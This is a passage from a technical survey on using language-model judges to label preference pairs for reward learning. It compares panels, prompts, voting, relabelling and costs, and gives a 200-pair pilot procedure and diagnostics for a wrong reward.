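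*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with code. Answer A is correct but terse, and answer B is polished but has a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers A with a probability of 62%, but two general-purpose judges each prefer it with a probability of only 15%. Pooled equally, the three prefer A 31% of the time, and collecting more comparisons only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

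Their method gives each judge k its own scores for the candidates. In simplified form, judge k's score for candidate i is

γ(k) × μ(i) + the judge's particular preference for i,

where μ(i) is the candidate's consensus score and γ(k) is how strongly the judge follows the consensus. In the example, γ is the same for all three judges, so weighting them by γ would change nothing. The expert's disagreement appears in the second term. The method can therefore show an experimenter where one judge departs from the rest, but deciding which side is right still takes some outside knowledge. Yu and colleagues state that γ does not measure a judge's overall quality.

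Using a strong model's answers in place of labels has a related flaw. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as the answer key overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. An experimenter who chose panel members this way would tend to pick models that repeat the strong model's errors.

Even good weights may not help a panel much if its members tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and using Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of answers. Even with access to the correct answers, neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent. The method of combining answers also mattered little in *MARS-RA*, where replacing Bradley–Terry with Rank Centrality lowered success rates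 only slightly.

### Changing the question

A new prompt can change a model's usual answer, which repeating the same prompt can't do. In the jury study, GPT-4's kappa on Natural Questions ranged from 0.518 with no examples in the prompt to 0.725 with examples and an instruction not to overthink. The better prompt closed most of the gap between GPT-4 and the panel of three. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 perform much worse, so a prompt that corrects one model's errors may cause errors in another.

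Verga and colleagues did not combine answers from different prompts. Pooling over prompts should follow the same rule as pooling over models. On the key-and-door grid, two prompts that don't point out the lock will probably fail on the same steps. A prompt that first has the model check whether the agent has the key is more likely to fail on different steps. If that prompt is clearly better on labelled pairs, the experimenter should use it alone, since averaging it with either of the others would bring back some of their errors.

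A more thorough approach divides the question into parts. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to compare 50,013 pairs of text responses on 87 qualities, such as clarity, correctness and detail. They used reference labels to learn how much weight to give each quality in the final choice. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 models improved.

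The gain in accuracy depended on the number of labels. In a test on four models, 32 labels from each of 17 data sources changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +2.2 percentage points, while 256 from each source raised it by 1.7 to 4.1 points. The method also requires many queries, because each model answers 174 about every pair (87 qualities in both presentation orders).

Part of the benefit may come from judging individual qualities separately from deciding how much each one matters. When two models chose different winners overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the individual qualities where both gave consistent answers. But they agreed only 66.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy, which are among the qualities that mattered most.

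A grid needs far fewer questions. The experimenter could ask whether the agent has the key, whether the door is open, and whether the move brings the agent closer to the key, the door or the goal. A model that ignores the lock when it judges the whole move might answer all these questions correctly. But the weighted sum that Cao and colleagues use would give distance to the key the same weight throughout the task, even though that distance stops mattering once the agent has picked up the key. The experimenter would need separate weights for each stage, and enough labelled pairs from each stage to learn them.

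## Choosing between a larger model, more repeats and more pairs

An experimenter with a fixed budget can spend it on a more accurate model, more answers per pair or more distinct pairs. The right choice depends on how much more the better model costs, how often the cheaper one makes the same mistake when asked again, and how hard it is to get new pairs.

### The cost of matching a larger model by voting

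If every pair is equally hard and every answer is independent, we can calculate how many votes a small model needs to match Llama-3 70B's 89% accuracy in Lock, then compare the cost of those votes with the cost of asking a large model once.

According to Tu and colleagues, GPT-4o costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. *Balancing the Budget* (2025), a study of how to divide spending on training data, puts the cost of a GPT-4o preference label at $0.0011 in February 2025, when a million tokens cost $2.50. That comes to about 440 tokens per label. With a model at a twentieth of the price, each label would cost $0.000055.

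The table applies these prices to 3,500 pairs, the number that Lin and colleagues used in Lock.

| Ranker | Accuracy of one answer | Votes needed to reach 89% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 54% | 235 | $45.24 |
| Small | 60% | 37 | $7.12 |
| Small | 65% | 17 | $3.27 |
| Small | 70% | 9 | $1.73 |
| Large | 89% | 1 | $3.85 |

A ranker as accurate as Mixtral (65%) could therefore roughly match the large model on cost, while one as accurate as Llama-3 8B (54%) would cost nearly twelve times as much as the large model. With a price ratio of 20, the break-even accuracy is about 64%. The result also depends on the task. Mixtral would need 7 votes to match Llama-3 70B in NoLock, but 41 in MultiLock.

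These vote counts are optimistic. If the small model's usual answer is wrong on more than 11% of pairs, no number of votes will raise its accuracy to 89%. But the small model may not have to match the large one. Five answers per pair from Mixtral were enough for agents to learn Lock with the potential-difference reward. At a twentieth of the price per answer, five answers cost a quarter as much as one from the large model.

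Prices change quickly, so the experimenter should use the current price ratio between the two candidate models. The ratio should compare price per answer, since a model that reasons at length before answering uses many more tokens than one that answers immediately.

### When the price matters

The large model costs less than $4 for a single set of 3,500 pairs, so voting with a smaller model could save a few dollars at most. An experimenter who can use the large model should probably do so. Human labels cost far more. *Balancing the Budget* quotes $0.67 for each one, about 600 times the price of a GPT-4o label.

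Price matters much more when the ranker runs throughout training. In *MARS-RA*, the robots make a decision every 32 steps, so a run of 50 million steps contains about 1.6 million decisions. Pass Gate takes two queries per decision and Collect Ball takes up to twelve. At GPT-4o's price per text label, one run would cost about $3,400 in Pass Gate and up to $20,600 in Collect Ball. A model at a twentieth of the price would cut this to about $170 and up to $1,030.

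A model that runs on the experimenter's own computers has no fee per answer, but extra answers take time. *MARS-RA* ran its Qwen3-VL models on four desktop computers with one graphics card each. Training for 50 million steps took up to 30 hours with the comparisons and up to 16 hours without them.

### More answers or more pairs

The choice between repeated answers and new pairs predates language models and arose when researchers began paying people online to label data cheaply and found that many labels were wrong. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) took 12 datasets with known labels, reversed labels at random and trained decision trees on the altered data.

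When new items were free, whether it was better to relabel old items or add new ones depended on how much the classifier could still learn from new items. On a mushroom dataset with labels that were right 60% of the time, relabelling the same 100 items worked better than adding new ones. With only 50 items and labels that were right 80% of the time, adding new items worked better. Relabelling soon stopped helping because a classifier can learn only a limited amount from 50 items, even if every label is right.

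Relabelling became more attractive when new items cost money. In one experiment, obtaining an item cost three times as much as labelling it once, so an item with one label cost 4 units and an item with five labels cost 8. If each label is right 60% of the time, the majority of five is right 68% of the time. The same money could therefore buy a set of items with 60% accurate labels or half as many items with 68% accurate labels. The smaller set produced better classifiers on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the other.

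In a simulated grid, a new pair requires almost nothing beyond the query, so new pairs are the better choice unless the ranker is weak and the score model already has plenty of them. On a physical robot, collecting each new pair takes time and may risk damage, so it makes sense to repeat queries on the pairs already collected.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reached a conclusion more favourable to new items. They derived an upper limit on a classifier's extra error when the total number of labels is fixed. With r labels per item, this limit is proportional to

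√r / (1 − 2β),

where β is the average probability that the labels on an item, taken together, assign to the wrong answer. More labels per item reduce β, but they also increase √r because the classifier sees fewer items. One label per item gives the lowest limit if labels are right at least 82.5% of the time.

For a ranker with 89% accuracy, the expression is 1.6 with one answer per pair and 2.0 with three, so one answer is better. For a ranker with 65% accuracy, it falls from 11.1 with one answer to 7.5 with three and 6.6 with five, so repeats are better. These values are limits on the error, not predictions of it. In experiments by Khetan and colleagues, one label per item was best even when the labels were much less accurate.

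In one of these experiments, a fifth of the simulated workers were always right and the rest guessed among ten categories, so only 28% of the labels were right. One label per item still gave the best result, as it did with real workers' labels of objects in photographs. The method can work with such poor labels because it compares each worker's answers with the classifier's predictions to identify who is guessing, and gives those workers less weight.

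A single language model counts as one worker, so there are no other workers to give less weight to. The method would suit an experimenter who has several rankers and sends each pair to one of them. But it assumes that a worker's chance of error depends only on the right answer, not on the particular item. It can therefore give too much weight to rankers that share a mistake, as can estimating accuracy from agreement.

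New pairs have another advantage if the ranker repeats its mistakes when asked about the same pair again but makes independent errors on similar pairs. The score model can then use answers about similar pairs to correct a mistake on one pair. If the ranker is 65% accurate, asking about the same pair five times leaves accuracy at 65%, while asking once about each of five similar pairs raises it to 76%. Neither repeats nor new pairs correct a mistake that the ranker makes on every pair of a certain kind.

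### What recent reward modelling does

In reward modelling for text, the number of judgements used per comparison varies. *ResponseRank* (2025) had four human judgements for each comparison but used only one for training, to imitate typical data collection. *TaP* (2025) has at least five language models judge each pair. Because of the cost, it uses GPT-4 as a judge only for answers to prompts that GPT-4 wrote.

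Other results suggest that simple labelling can be enough, but that extra pairs help little unless they are checked. *AIR* (2025) found that scoring each response once, with no randomness in the model's choice of words, worked better than more complicated ways of combining judgements. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set barely improved its reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 of the checked pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

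The choice of pairs also matters. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) presents a method for selecting the most informative comparisons within a given budget and predicts that it helps most when the budget is small, such as 175 pairs. In the key-and-door grid, it might help to add more steps taken before the agent has the key, since these are a likely source of errors.

At some point, additional pairs barely change the ranking. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had Qwen3-VL 8B compare paintings in sets of 50, with 1,225 possible pairs per set. A ranking based on 612 of those pairs correlated at 0.986 with the ranking based on all of them. This shows that the model's ranking was stable, but it could still have been wrong. The test was also easier than ranking states, since each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons.

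### A pilot with 200 pairs

A small pilot can show whether repeats help a particular ranker on a particular task:

1. Draw about 200 pairs at random from the kind that the agent will meet, including some from every stage of the task, and fix the correct order of each.
2. Query the small model ten times on each pair, five times in each order, with the prompt and temperature planned for the full run.
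3. Count how many of the ten answers are right for each pair.
4. Calculate the accuracy of a majority vote with 1, 3, 5 and 9 answers.
5. Stop adding votes where the curve flattens.
6. Query the larger model once on each of the same pairs.

For step 4, the experimenter should average over every possible selection of three or five from the ten answers, because using only the first three or five would discard information. If seven of the ten answers are right, for example, a majority vote of three is right in 98 of the 120 possible selections, or about 82%.

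At the prices above, the small model's 2,000 answers would cost 11 cents. The correct orderings may cost more, because a program can supply them on a grid but other tasks may need a person. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that a human label takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes and costs $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, so 200 pairs would cost $20 to $140.

The next two tables use invented numbers for two rankers, A and B. Both give the right answer 64% of the time. The first table shows how many of the 200 pairs had each number of right answers.

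| Right answers out of ten | Ranker A | Ranker B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 8 | 60 | 15 |
| 7 | 60 | 0 |
| 6 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 35 |

The second shows the accuracy of the majority vote.

| Votes | Ranker A | Ranker B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 71.2% | 63.7% |
| 5 | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| 9 | 80.0% | 62.5% |

Ranker A is worth querying about five times per pair. Each extra vote up to the fifth adds about 3 percentage points of accuracy, and each one from the sixth to the ninth adds less than 1. Repeating queries to Ranker B is not worthwhile, because it gives the same answer every time on 135 of the 200 pairs, and 35 of those answers are wrong.

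Two hundred pairs are enough to tell these rankers apart. Taking nine votes raises A's accuracy by 16 points, with a 95% interval of about ±4 points. It changes B's by −1.5 ± 2.3 points, which rules out a useful improvement. The accuracies are less precise than the gains, at about ±6 points, so the pilot is too small to distinguish two rankers whose accuracies are almost equal.

The experimenter should include the larger model in the pilot because a good score on a general test doesn't guarantee good labels. *AIR* compared Llama-3.1 70B, which scored 84.0 on RewardBench, with a specialised reward model that scored 94.3. Training on Llama's preferences gave results 1.4 points better on average.

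The pilot measures the accuracy of the labels, but the agent learns from the score model. If large and small answers differ in price by a factor of 20, the price of 10,000 small-model answers could buy:

- one small-model answer on each of 10,000 pairs
- five small-model answers on each of 2,000 pairs
- one large-model answer on each of 500 pairs.

The large model's labels would be the most accurate but would cover the fewest states. The experimenter can train a score model on each of the three sets of labels and test the score models on the 200 pilot pairs, as long as none of those pairs appear in the training data. The experimenter could also run this test on a tenth of the budget, but that might overstate the benefit of new pairs, because a score model with little data gains more from each new pair.

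### Sending split pairs to a larger model

A mixed strategy saves money by asking the small model first and sending a pair to the larger model only if the small model's answers disagree. For example, the experimenter could ask Ranker A or B about each pair three times, accept unanimous answers, and send the remaining pairs to a large model that is right on 89% of them and costs 20 times as much per answer.

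| | Ranker A | Ranker B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs sent to the large model | 68% | 19% |
| Unanimous but wrong | 6% | 26% |
| Final accuracy | 87% | 72% |
| Cost compared with using only the large model | 83% | 34% |

The strategy saves the most money with Ranker B, but it also works worst there. B's repeated answers seldom disagree, so few pairs are sent to the large model, and 26% of all pairs keep a wrong label because they are not sent. Without a ground truth, a user would notice the low cost but not these errors. With Ranker A, the strategy catches most of the errors but saves only a sixth of the cost. These estimates may also be too optimistic, because pairs that split the small model's votes may be harder for the large model as well.

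Tu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini often gave the same wrong answer in both orders. Across four tasks, they discarded the 34% to 38% of pairs on which the model contradicted itself when they reversed the order, but only 65% to 72% of the remaining labels were right. Even if a larger model had judged every discarded pair correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only 78% to 82%.

Discarding split pairs is cheaper than sending them on. Tu and colleagues also tried keeping them with a label of one half, which marks the two recordings as equally good. This harmed their reward model early in training, when the recordings in many pairs were hard to tell apart. Lin and colleagues' method, by contrast, relies on split votes to bring the reward close to zero. The two studies use different kinds of pairs, so the experimenter may need to try both discarding split pairs and keeping them.

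Sheng and colleagues found the same problem in relabelling. They tested a rule that always added another label to the items whose labels were most evenly divided. It worked at first but eventually did worse than giving every item the same number of labels, because it kept relabelling a few divided items and never relabelled those whose labels agreed but were wrong.

Part of the problem is that the majority's share of the votes is a poor measure of certainty. If we start with no idea how accurate the labels are, three labels that all agree leave a 6% chance that the majority is on the wrong side, and a 2–1 vote leaves a 31% chance. A 600–400 vote is more divided than either but leaves almost no chance. Using this probability to choose which items to label again worked better than giving every item the same number of labels.

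Sheng and colleagues got their best results by combining this probability with the uncertainty of a classifier trained on the labels. With labels that were 60% accurate, the combination gave an average accuracy of 79.5% over the 12 datasets, compared with 73.7% when every item received the same number of labels. The classifier's uncertainty alone gave 78.8%, and the labels' uncertainty alone gave 76.4%.

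For states, the experimenter could train several score models and send a pair to the larger model if the score models disagree about it, or if they all contradict an answer that the small model gave on every repeat. This can expose an isolated mistake, but not one that the small model makes across a group of similar pairs.

The larger model should therefore also check a random sample of the unanimous answers. If the larger model is right on 89% of pairs and all the unanimous answers are right, the two models will disagree on about 11 of every 100 pairs checked. With Ranker B, they would disagree on about 36. Checking a tenth of B's unanimous answers would raise the cost from 34% to 42% of the large model's price, and would show that the savings come from accepting wrong answers.

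### Signs that the reward is wrong although the votes agree

This check will fail if the larger model makes the same mistake, but the error may still show up in the scores or in the agent's behaviour. Tu and colleagues tested their rewards on two recordings of a robot arm pressing a button. In one, the arm presses the button and stays there. In the other, it presses the button and then moves away, so the button springs back. The full method's rewards followed the hand-written reward fairly well. Two simplified versions gave odd rewards on the second recording. One had an unexpected peak at step 146, and the other stayed high from step 130 to step 145.

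An experimenter can do the same on the grid by scoring each state along a correct route and along a route that ends in a useless corner. Several signs point to a systematic error:

- The score falls along part of the correct route, such as the walk to the key.
- The agent's total reward keeps rising, but it doesn't reach the goal more often.
- Agents with different random starting weights all get stuck in the same kind of place, such as against the wall nearest the goal.
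- Doubling the number of votes changes neither the scores nor the agent's behaviour.
- A reworded prompt reverses many unanimous answers about one stage of the task.
- An agent with the same settings learns the task from ground-truth rankings, so the learning algorithm is not at fault.

A difference between the learned reward and a hand-written one is weaker evidence. Tu and colleagues compared their method with PEBBLE, which learns from comparisons based on the hand-written reward. PEBBLE's reward matched the hand-written one more closely in the button task, but agents trained with Tu and colleagues' method succeeded more often.
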